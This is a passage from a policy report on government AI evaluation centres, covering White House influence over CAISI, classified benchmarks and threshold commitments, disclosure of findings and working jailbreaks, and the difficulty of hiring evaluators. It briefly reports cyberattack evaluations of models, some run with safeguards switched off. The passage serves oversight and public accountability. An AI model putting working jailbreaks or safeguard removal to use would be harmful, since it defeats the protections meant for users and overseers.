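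On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

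The Associated Press followed on 8 November with an account from two former government officials, who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not name the office. The two accounts may describe the same change. Both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

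Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should explain decisions of such public consequence and were not doing so. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but officials could mislead the public just by choosing which reports to release. Suppose a centre tests 20 models and finds ten of them dangerous. If officials release eight of the reassuring reports and two of the alarming ones, readers will think that one model in five is dangerous, when the true figure is one in two.

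When reports stop, outsiders can no longer see where CAISI's findings disagree with other measures, as they could in an earlier dispute. In May CAISI published its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement does not prove bias. The suspicion arose before anyone reported a White House role in running the centre, so being a civilian body in the Commerce Department had not protected CAISI from it.

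Supporters of the move can argue that findings are useless if they never reach the people who decide. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration restricted it. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The section on AI threats in a June national security memo mentioned security officials but not CAISI. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer.

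This is a decent argument for including evaluators in the meetings. Some people told the Associated Press they hoped closeness would also bring money, but that is more speculative because Congress approves the centre's budget.

Being close to the White House also makes it easier for officials there to give evaluators orders. The arrangement is informal, and nobody has published what Cairncross and Kratsios are allowed to do. They might only read the results, or they might choose which models to test and hold back reports they dislike. A one-page published order could define their powers and still let the evaluators brief them every day.

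### The British comparison

UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so it is formally no more independent than CAISI. It may even have closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director.

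Yet the UK AI Security Institute publishes critical results about named models, including Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and gave an account of its own failure in July. It also sometimes announces tests in advance. In its study of open models, it said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights were public, so readers would have known a result was missing if none had followed.

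The comparison suggests that a government can keep evaluators inside government without silencing them. It is imperfect because most of the companies the British institute tests are foreign, and an unflattering report on OpenAI does much less political damage to a British minister than it would to an American one. British openness also depends on ministers continuing to allow it. Outsiders do not know what the institute has held back, so they cannot be sure that its published results are typical.

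### Secret methods and common standards

A standard is useful because different people can apply it and get comparable results. People who can't see the method can't apply it or tell its owners where it is wrong. By this argument, a classified benchmark cannot be the common standard for evaluating models, however good it is.

Secrecy rules out a shared standard for most of those who would use one, including universities, private auditors and most of the ten members of the international network. It does not rule out every standard, because intelligence agencies in allied countries can share a classified procedure and check one another's work. But only a small group would then be looking for mistakes, and the NSA, which both sets the threshold and applies it, would probably dominate that group.

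The usual reply is that governments can publish their methods while keeping the tasks and thresholds classified. The Kimi K3 assessment is a good test of this, because UK AISI and CAISI published part of it in full, described another part and left out a third:

- **The public benchmark.** ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and never got as far as running its own code on the target. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can repeat the test.
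- **The private range.** On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Outsiders cannot run the range, but they know its token limit, its size and the ways in which it is easier than a real network. They can judge what the score means, though they have to trust that the range works as described.
- **The American models.** The comparison models were "unnamed", as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out, and the evaluators had switched off their safeguards. Outsiders can neither repeat this part nor interpret it fully.

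The missing names matter because an average can hide how each model scored. Shen gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2% and the American average as 76.2%, a gap of 44 points. If that average came from two models that both scored about 76%, the Chinese model was far behind each of them. If one scored 95% and the other 57%, it was only 25 points behind the weaker one. Even with the method published, readers cannot tell which case applies.

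So the reply works well for tasks, provided that evaluators also say which models they tested. They can strengthen it by publishing tasks they have retired, so that outsiders can check whether the questions were any good. The reply also depends on agencies continuing to publish. The Kimi K3 assessment referred readers to earlier reports for the way it combined scores from several tests, and those reports were available only because CAISI had published them before the halt.

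Secrecy works less well for thresholds. The NSA has a reason to hide the exact score, since a developer could aim just below it. But an official can move a secret threshold without anybody noticing. The NSA could describe the threshold publicly in words, such as "able to take over a defended company network without human help in most attempts", and keep the exact score secret.

The NSA could also prove later that it had not changed the threshold. It would write the threshold in a file, add a long random number and publish the file's hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the file but practically impossible to turn back into it. An inspector with a clearance could then compute the hash of the threshold file in use. If the NSA had changed the threshold after seeing a model's result, the hashes would not match, though a match would not show that the threshold was sensible. Without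 the random number, an outsider could compute the hash of every likely threshold, perhaps a few hundred, and see which one matched.

A disclosure rule along these lines might look like this:

| Part of the evaluation | Developer | Other agencies | Allied governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and its limits | As soon as it is ready | As soon as it is ready | Before the model reaches them | At release, or after repair of a serious fault |
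| Models tested, method, budget and number of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the finding |
| Transcripts | Those it needs for repairs | Only those who check the work | By agreement | Short extracts |
| Tasks | When retired, apart from those in transcripts | Only other evaluators | Some, in exchange for theirs | When retired, if harmless |
| Working jailbreaks | At once | After repair | After repair | After repair, if harmless |
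| Threshold | Description in words | Exact score for those with clearance | Exact score by agreement | Description in words and the hash |

For nuclear weapons, where the method of grading is itself secret, the public could get little more than the finding.

### What formal independence would require

How well a disclosure rule works depends on the people who apply it. Evaluators who can lose their jobs or budgets for publishing an awkward result will be tempted to find a reason to withhold it.

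The director would need a fixed term, perhaps five years, and protection from dismissal without a stated cause. CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026, and Khanna's letter suggests that Congress never learned exactly why. Courts might strike down strong protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not give it to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A duty to send Congress written reasons before a dismissal is easier to defend, though it would not stop a determined president.

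Publication should be the default. Under the AI Action Plan, the centre publishes assessments "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge. A law could require the centre to publish each assessment within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, unless a named official certifies in writing which parts must stay secret and for how long. The centre should also publish the number of assessments it has withheld, so that readers can see when officials might be releasing only the convenient ones. Any outside instruction to delay or change a finding should be in writing, with a copy to Congress.

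Developers give CAISI access by agreement, and under such a rule some might offer less if they expected every embarrassing result to be published. But a rule that applied to all developers would spare evaluators from bargaining over each report. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, so at least one large developer doesn't seem afraid of a stronger civilian tester, though it may simply prefer one to the NSA.

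A separate budget would stop the Commerce Department or the White House from quietly withholding money from the centre. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress voted and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, so a third of the money is temporary. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the ceiling that House appropriators have set, and a draft bill would authorise $100 million. More money alone would not make the centre independent, since UK AISI has almost six times as much money as the centre and still answers to a minister.

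The AI Security and Innovation Act would also establish the centre in law and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. But each of those departments has interests of its own, and the War Department already includes the NSA. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still ask its director to delay a report. The publication rule would do more to prevent such delays than moving the centre would, and the commerce secretary could adopt it as department policy without Congress.

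## Why the specialists are hard to hire

Governments compete for evaluators with the companies whose models they test. In 2026 Anthropic offered at least $320,000 a year for a cyber evaluator, while CAISI offered at most $197,200 for an agent-security researcher. Slow recruitment, nationality rules and short contracts further reduce the number of candidates. CAISI has also lost two directors since April.

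### The people an evaluation needs

"Technical staff" covers at least five jobs, and very few people can do more than two of them well.

- Machine-learning engineers bring out a model's full ability. They write prompts, build the harness, give the model tools and sometimes retrain it. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job notice, distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the systems that run them. Either could work for an AI developer or almost any large technology company.
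- Offensive-security experts know how to break into computers. They design cyber ranges and judge whether a model's attack would work on a real network. They could also work for a security company, a bank, an intelligence agency or a developer. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes nearly the same job, including experiments that elicit and measure what agents can do in realistic attacks.
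- Biologists and chemists write questions, grade answers and run laboratory trials. Their other employers are universities, drug companies and, increasingly, developers.
- Statisticians work out how many runs a test needs and how far to trust the score. Insurers, banks and drug companies hire them too, and OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* offers similar work measuring how often the company's filters block too much or too little.
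- Infrastructure and security engineers keep the test running, the agents contained and the weights safe. Cloud companies and developers need them for their own systems.

Agencies often want two of these skills in one person, and people who know both virology and machine learning, for example, are much rarer than people who know only one of them. NIST advertised for a CAISI biology evaluator who could adapt biological AI models, build software for testing them, calculate the uncertainty of the results and assess what they meant for national security. In October 2026 UK AISI's chemistry and biology team was looking for a senior software engineer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Current openings*.

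### Pay

NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) gives CAISI's pay range for 2026. The EU AI Office hires its technology specialists as contract staff in a grade called Function Group IV, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The basic pay for that grade comes from a vacancy notice at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The other two notices in the comparison are one for an offensive-security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*.

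| Employer | Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Technical staff, five levels | £65,000–£145,000 |
| CAISI | Agent-security researcher | $121,785–$197,200 |
| EU AI Office | Technology specialist | About €53,000–€77,000 basic |
| Alan Turing Institute | Offensive-security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluator | $320,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Cyber-risk researcher | $380,000–$500,000, plus equity |
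| OpenAI | Data scientist | $347,000–$400,000, plus equity |

The lowest salary Anthropic advertised for a cyber evaluator is 62% above the highest at CAISI. For statisticians, OpenAI's lowest figure is 76% above CAISI's highest, before any equity (a stake in the company). The best-paid people earn more than these ranges show. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at the top companies can easily get seven-figure pay packages.

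Trainees can also earn more than senior officials. In 2026 Anthropic offered research fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, which would come to $200,200 over a full year, slightly more than CAISI's maximum pay.

Anthropic pays its London fellows £2,310 a week, about a fifth less than the American rate at the exchange rate Transformer used. If other London salaries are lower by a similar amount, UK AISI has a smaller pay gap to close than American salaries suggest. The institute also pays far more than ordinary civil service rates. At its top level, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605, though the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. EU staff pay very little tax, so their basic salaries are worth more than they look.

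Public bodies also compete with one another. UK AISI's lowest salary is £13,500 more than the highest salary the Turing Institute offered its offensive-security researcher. The Turing researcher also had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, the most demanding clearance that UK AISI lists. Some of UK AISI's recruits would therefore probably otherwise work for other parts of the British state.

### Slow recruitment

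Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Transformer that candidates for the EU AI Office had taken other jobs during the several months it took to process their applications. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn, though the Office has since filled it. That autumn the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. By mid-2026 it had only "more than 140", over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

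The Commission's latest call may not be much faster. It covers about 40 posts, including lawyers and paralegals, that should come up during 2027 if the budget allows. Candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 and also register in a second database. The Commission may then invite them to a multiple-choice test and an interview, but passing the test doesn't guarantee a job. Someone who applied in September and started the following June would have waited nine months, which is longer than models took to go from never finishing a British cyber range to solving the institute's hardest one.

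NIST classed CAISI's biology evaluator as an IT specialist, so applicants had to show IT-related experience that demonstrated, among other things, customer service. They could not qualify through education, even with a doctorate in virology. For the higher of the job's two grades, NIST gave "numerous highly-cited relevant scientific publications" as an example of the experience it wanted, but it would read only the first two pages of a résumé. NIST used a faster hiring procedure meant for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", but a strong scientist who had never applied for a federal job could still fail at the first stage.

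UK AISI's selection process has up to six stages, including a research interview, a technical assessment and a final interview with senior leaders. That is a lot, but specialists with unusual skills are hard to judge quickly, and a bad hire is expensive for a small team. The delay between stages probably matters more than the number of stages.

### Nationality and clearance

CAISI requires American citizenship for its research posts, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Anthropic sponsors visas, so a foreign security specialist can take a job testing Claude there but not at CAISI.

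The EU AI Office hires only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI experts was very small. Many of those in demand move to the United States for higher pay or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

Britain can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. This widens the pool for unclassified work much more than for secret work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, at least ten. A Canadian engineer who moved to London in 2026 could start testing safeguards after basic checks, but would normally have to wait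 until 2036 for Developed Vetting.

A citizenship rule is easy to defend for staff who work on nuclear questions or tests that use the NSA's own hacking methods, but harder to defend for a statistician who works on published benchmarks. Agencies could lose fewer candidates by requiring citizenship only for particular tests, though a small team might then struggle to cover its classified work.

### Job security and turnover

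People have traditionally accepted lower pay in government partly because the jobs were secure, but many evaluation jobs are not. The EU AI Office's contracts last one year at first and six at most. NIST may require a one-year trial period for its biology evaluator, after which the job ends unless the government certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". OpenAI can also dismiss its researchers at will, but it pays them far more.

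Conflict-of-interest rules can also make it harder for specialists to move into government. NIST requires a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. A former employee of an AI developer who still owns shares in the company may have to sell them or avoid working on its models. The rule is reasonable, but there are so few frontier developers that an engineer who can't work on one company's models is excluded from a large part of the work.

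CAISI's leadership has been even less secure than its junior posts. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was gone within days. The Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being brought on board, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration.

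Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November, when the Associated Press also reported staff departures.

The people who know most about eliciting a frontier model's abilities have usually worked for a company that builds one. If the Post's account of Burns is right, these specialists, and not only candidates for director, now have to wonder whether they could lose a government job over a quarrel between the White House and a former employer.

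UK AISI has also lost senior researchers. In October it was looking for a new research director, and by November its careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Neither departure appears to have been political, and good researchers often change jobs, but both left despite the institute's money and calmer politics.

### Computing and budgets

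Researchers who want to study frontier models need computing power as well as a salary. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing. Over a year that would be $180,000, nearly as much as CAISI's highest salary. UK AISI promises its recruits "ample compute" and access to several companies' models before release.

The institute is well funded. Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $89 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026. Spread over three years, that would increase the yearly budget by about 60%.

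CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. In December 2025 the centre was expanding to carry out 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Split equally, the regular budget would give each task less than $600,000, which would cover about three senior salaries and leave little for computing. Kratsios told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

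### How many teams

A simple sum shows roughly how many people an evaluation centre needs:

reviews open at once = reviews a year × days per review / 365

Suppose a government carries out 20 reviews a year, each occupying a full team for 30 days. On average, about 1.6 reviews (20 × 30 / 365) will be open at once. One team working every day could finish only 12 a year, so it would fall steadily behind. Twenty is realistic, since CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations in a little under two years, although many were probably shorter than 30 days.

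Two teams would be enough if models arrived at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the number of open reviews follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1.6 open reviews, more than two would be open 23% of the time, more than three 8% and more than four 3%. Releases are likely to cluster more than this, because developers hurry to respond to each other's launches. A centre would therefore need about four teams to avoid regular queues.

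If each team has two machine-learning engineers, two hackers, a biologist, a chemist, a statistician and an infrastructure engineer, four teams would have 32 people. If staff spend 60% of their time on live reviews and the rest building new tests, repairing old ones and taking holidays, the centre needs 53 people to keep four teams on reviews. At the middle of CAISI's pay range, their salaries would cost about $8.5 million a year, or 85% of the centre's regular budget. Giving each of them an Anthropic fellow's computing allowance would cost another $9.5 million, though developers may run their own models for evaluators without charge.

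These assumptions are rough. Teams can share a statistician, and a model that is clearly behind the frontier doesn't need 30 days. But an average doesn't show what happens when one person leaves. If a centre has only one virologist and needs six months to replace her, about 10 of its 20 reviews that year will go ahead without a virologist.

### Is money the main obstacle?

UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is worth about $196,000 at Transformer's exchange rate, almost exactly the maximum at CAISI, its US counterpart. Yet UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and CAISI is tiny. Salaries affect whether people accept a post, but the top salary cannot explain much of this difference, even if San Francisco's developers are harder to compete with than London's. The size of the two budgets explains far more of it, because budgets determine how many posts there are.

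The EU AI Office is a less useful test because it has low pay, slow hiring and a citizenship rule all at once. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, which low pay or slow hiring could explain but the citizenship rule could not. Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from UK AISI to the AI Office, so pay can't be the only thing that matters.

Some specialists do give up a great deal of money. Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, Simon Möller left Google for the EU AI Office, and Burns was ready to leave Anthropic for CAISI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he did not leave for a government job. Such cases are also a biased sample, because newspapers seldom report on people who read a government job notice and decide not to apply.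 Interviews with people who turned down an offer would be better evidence.

Governments can also offer specialists work that developers can't. A UK AISI evaluator can compare unreleased models from several companies, while an engineer at OpenAI mostly sees OpenAI's. This advantage depends on the companies' cooperation and looked less certain after the institute did not evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

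Another attraction is the freedom to choose research questions and publish the answers, which UK AISI advertises. CAISI's December 2025 notice also mentioned research papers for publication, but six months later the White House told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models. This is a serious loss for scientists, because their next employers will judge them largely by their published work, as NIST itself does when it hires for its senior grades.

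People who accept less pay to influence policy need to believe they will have some influence. Transformer found that CAISI had little say in the restrictions on Anthropic's models or in the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6. In July the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

Pay is probably still the largest single obstacle to hiring a machine-learning engineer or a hacker who has an offer from an AI developer, and no government is likely to match $850,000. But an evaluation centre needs only 50 or 100 people, so it can do without the typical engineer as long as it doesn't lose the few who would work for less. Citizenship rules and nine-month waits turn some of them away, and a centre that dismisses a director for having worked at Anthropic will probably lose more of them.

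## What governments have tried in order to hire and keep them

UK AISI, one of the largest government teams of evaluators, hires specialists outside the civil service's usual pay scales and competitions. The United States has relied more on the Tech Force, a programme that offers young engineers two-year jobs. It had filled about half of its first 1,000 places by November 2026. Governments have also borrowed staff, signed research agreements with testing companies and shared one team among several agencies. Many of the people they bring in have worked for an AI developer or may want to later, which creates conflicts of interest.

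### Special pay and fast hiring in Britain

Britain normally hires civil servants through open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act when the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 UK AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted usually started a new job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the two bodies then tried out "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of role without open competition. Candidates still have technical and behavioural interviews, the institute reports on its appointments, and the Commission publishes the senior ones. The Commission later raised the institute's allowance and offered the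 scheme to other organisations.

The AI Security Institute also pays outside the government's standard scale for digital staff, according to its job notice *Workstream Lead*. In an advertisement from spring 2025, copied on the job site Jobijoba, the top package was £145,000, of which £68,770 was salary and the rest the technical allowance. The total is still the same, and a recruit with another offer will mostly notice that. But £5,835 of it has moved from the allowance to salary, which adds about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

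Since early 2024 the institute has grown from two dozen researchers to over 100 technical staff. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

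It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the fast route. The institute also had money, early access to models and close links to the prime minister's office, and the Commission does not say how long the institute's hiring now takes. The scheme probably mattered most for candidates who already had an offer elsewhere. It does not speed up security vetting. The Commission also describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", so some people hired this way may later have to compete for a permanent post.

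Headcount also doesn't show how many people have left. If a team grows steadily from 24 people to 100 over two years, and a fifth of its staff leave each year, it has to hire about 100 people to gain 76. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, called the job his favourite to date. He left because he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons, where he planned to start a non-profit research organisation, so better pay might not have kept him.

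The institute can do more about workload. Several of its staff have taken sick leave because of stress, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The report attributed the stress to the intense timetable for testing unreleased models and to staff's fears about the technology. More evaluators per review would help with the timetable. The extra money announced in October could pay for them, but the same budget included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, AFP reported, and that lab will presumably try to hire some of the same biologists.

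### The Tech Force

OPM, the US federal personnel office, announced the Tech Force in December 2025. The program offers early-career technologists one- to two-year jobs under Schedule A, a legal authority that lets agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

OPM advertises each kind of job, screens the applicants and sends a list of suitable people, called a shared certificate, to many agencies at once. An agency picks someone from the list, makes an offer, arranges any security clearance and pays the salary. By spring 2026, three certificates listed just over 700 people, including 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*.

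Agencies found candidates faster than they could get them started. By late May they had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, an increase of nearly 90 a month (Alder, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). If that rate holds, the first cohort will reach 1,000 around May 2027, eight months later than planned. By then, its earliest members will be halfway through their terms.

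Federal officials have given several reasons for the delay. Kupor called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" in Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer said recruits took a long time to start even after the programme had found them. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily put on leave over it. Schedule A shortens one stage of hiring and leaves most of the others unchanged.

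The programme's 500 recruits would also replace only about 3% of the technology staff the federal government has lost. By June 2026 it had about 16,700 fewer than when Trump took office, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

Few of the 500 are likely to be testing frontier models. LawAI found that the programme concentrates on modernising government computer systems and does not list evaluation among its projects, although evaluation would fit its aims. Executive Order 14409 did little to change this. Section 2(f), in the part of the order on defending networks, gave OPM 60 days, until 1 August, to expand the Tech Force's "Information Cybersecurity Specialist hiring and placement pathways". That job, which OPM had opened in April, is for people who protect government systems. Section 3, which created the classified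 benchmark, gave the NSA and its partners no new hiring power.

On 3 August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of outside recruits should be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*). In July, it also opened a branch of the Tech Force for the War Department, to hire hundreds of engineers who have built operational software (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). A few of these engineers might work on the benchmark at the NSA.

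The Tech Force could also fail to place many of the candidates it screens, as the Presidential Management Fellows programme did before it closed in 2025. Like the Tech Force, that programme screened candidates centrally and left agencies to hire them. Over its last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job. LawAI blames an $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each fellow they hired, and long waits during which candidates found other work. Agencies hiring through the Tech Force have to pay salaries from their existing budgets. LawAI suggests that Congress set aside money for this and that OPM match candidates to agencies, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors, so that agencies don't waste time competing for the same people.

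Two-year terms are a poor fit for classified evaluation work. A security clearance typically takes two to six months, and sometimes longer, and a six-month wait uses up a quarter of the term before the recruit can see a classified test. Agencies can grant interim clearances, which let people start while the investigation continues, but LawAI finds that agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the full clearance will be denied. Agencies could also start new recruits on unclassified tests.

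A team whose members all serve two-year terms also loses half of them every year. The White House could reduce this loss by granting former fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which would let agencies hire them permanently without a new competition. Peace Corps volunteers already get this eligibility for a few years after their service.

### Borrowing staff

In a secondment, a specialist works temporarily for an agency while keeping her job at the organisation that lent her. Secondments can bring in experienced people who would not apply for an entry-level post or give up their careers to join government.

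CISA, which advises the NSA on designating models, had roughly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. ExecutiveGov reported that the BRIDGE AI Act, proposed by Republican Representative Vince Fong, would set up a pilot programme at CISA to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, FFRDCs, universities and private companies.

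Scientists from national laboratories often hold clearances already, so they could start on secret work quickly. University researchers could help with statistics and biology, but most would need vetting for anything classified. Company engineers know the newest models best but have the most serious conflicts of interest. All of them have employers who may want them back while the government still needs them. For example, when a developer releases a new model, CISA would need engineers from rival companies, but those companies are likely to need them most at the same time.

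Fong's bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. So will a bill that two Democrats reintroduced in October, though their party could revive it in the new Congress. The Democrats' bill would create a task force from across CISA's divisions that would identify gaps in the agency's AI workforce, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The two bills would complement each other well, because CISA would know which specialists it lacked before it borrowed any.

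### People who come from developers and go back to them

The Tech Force plans to borrow engineering managers from its partner companies, including the frontier model developers OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The managers must take unpaid leave or resign, and the first was due to start in late spring, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). In January, Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how the managers would avoid conflicts of interest.

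A company doesn't pay an official's salary while she is on unpaid leave, but her shares in the company may be worth more than that salary. Suppose an engineer has $600,000 in company shares that become hers in equal parts over four years, and she leaves after one year to spend two years at CAISI. If she forfeits the remaining $450,000, she loses more than the $394,400 CAISI would pay her over two years at its highest salary, which few people would accept. If she keeps the shares, she has a large stake in the success of a company whose models her colleagues are testing. LawAI found that the Tech Force expects participants to keep such pay, but the companies will have to review each case, and agencies' ethics offices may have to as well.

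Governments have several remedies, and each makes hiring harder in its own way.

Financial disclosure, which NIST already requires, is the cheapest option for the agency, though it puts off people who dislike sharing their finances. Disclosure alone does little about conflicts of interest, because officials still own the shares they report.

Recusal keeps an engineer from reviewing her former employer's models. A centre with eight machine-learning engineers can usually find two others for that review, but a centre with two loses half its expertise, along with the person who probably knows that company's models best. A reasonable compromise would be to let her give written advice on prompts and tools before the test, but not score the answers or draft the findings.

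A waiting period after government service deals with the opposite problem, an evaluator who goes easy on a company because she hopes to work there. Of the remedies, it costs recruits the most. An evaluator on a two-year term needs another job soon, and a one-year ban on joining any developer she had tested could cost her $320,000, the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for a cyber evaluator. In the Tech Force, by contrast, partner companies promise to consider former participants for jobs. A narrower rule might deter fewer people. For example, an agency could forbid evaluators to discuss jobs with a developer during a review of its model and for three months afterwards.

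Former developer staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) appear able to produce work critical of developers. According to the institute's biographies, its chief technology officer had led OpenAI's governance team, and other leaders had run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute still published the finding that OpenAI's Astra completed supply-chain attacks in simulation. This does not prove that old loyalties never affect its work. But a rule against hiring anyone from a developer would have excluded some of Britain's most senior evaluators, and the rule's benefit is much harder to demonstrate than that loss.

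### Contracts and research agreements

An agency that cannot hire experts can have a company do the work. Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem under a cooperative research agreement with CAISI's predecessor, announced in February 2025. In such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but does not pay the company. FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale knew how to build a test.

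The agreement gave CAISSI a test it would have struggled to build alone, at very little cost. The first benchmark took about 20 months to appear. Setting up the partnership probably took some of that time, so a second benchmark might come sooner. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "easily" build more in any field the government cared about. He also said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

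Scale's independence is a more serious concern. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement. Scale is also a Tech Force partner, so it may nominate some of its own employees for government jobs, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. There is no evidence that Meta has influenced DualChem, but CAISI should keep the secret questions away from Meta's engineers and run the test on Meta's models itself.

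The EU AI Office also seeks outside technical help, through tenders and its power to appoint experts for an evaluation. It must consider experts' contracts with developers over at least the previous year, but it will struggle to apply this requirement strictly because the companies that know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers. If it rejected all of them, it would be left mainly with universities and companies with little experience.

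A government agency that contracts out the work still needs its own experts to write the specification, notice when the contractor has misconfigured a sandbox, and judge whether the finished test measures the right thing. Without them, the agency would have to take the contractor's word for the quality of the work. UK AISI expects its workstream leads to oversee research by outside organisations.

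### Grants and training

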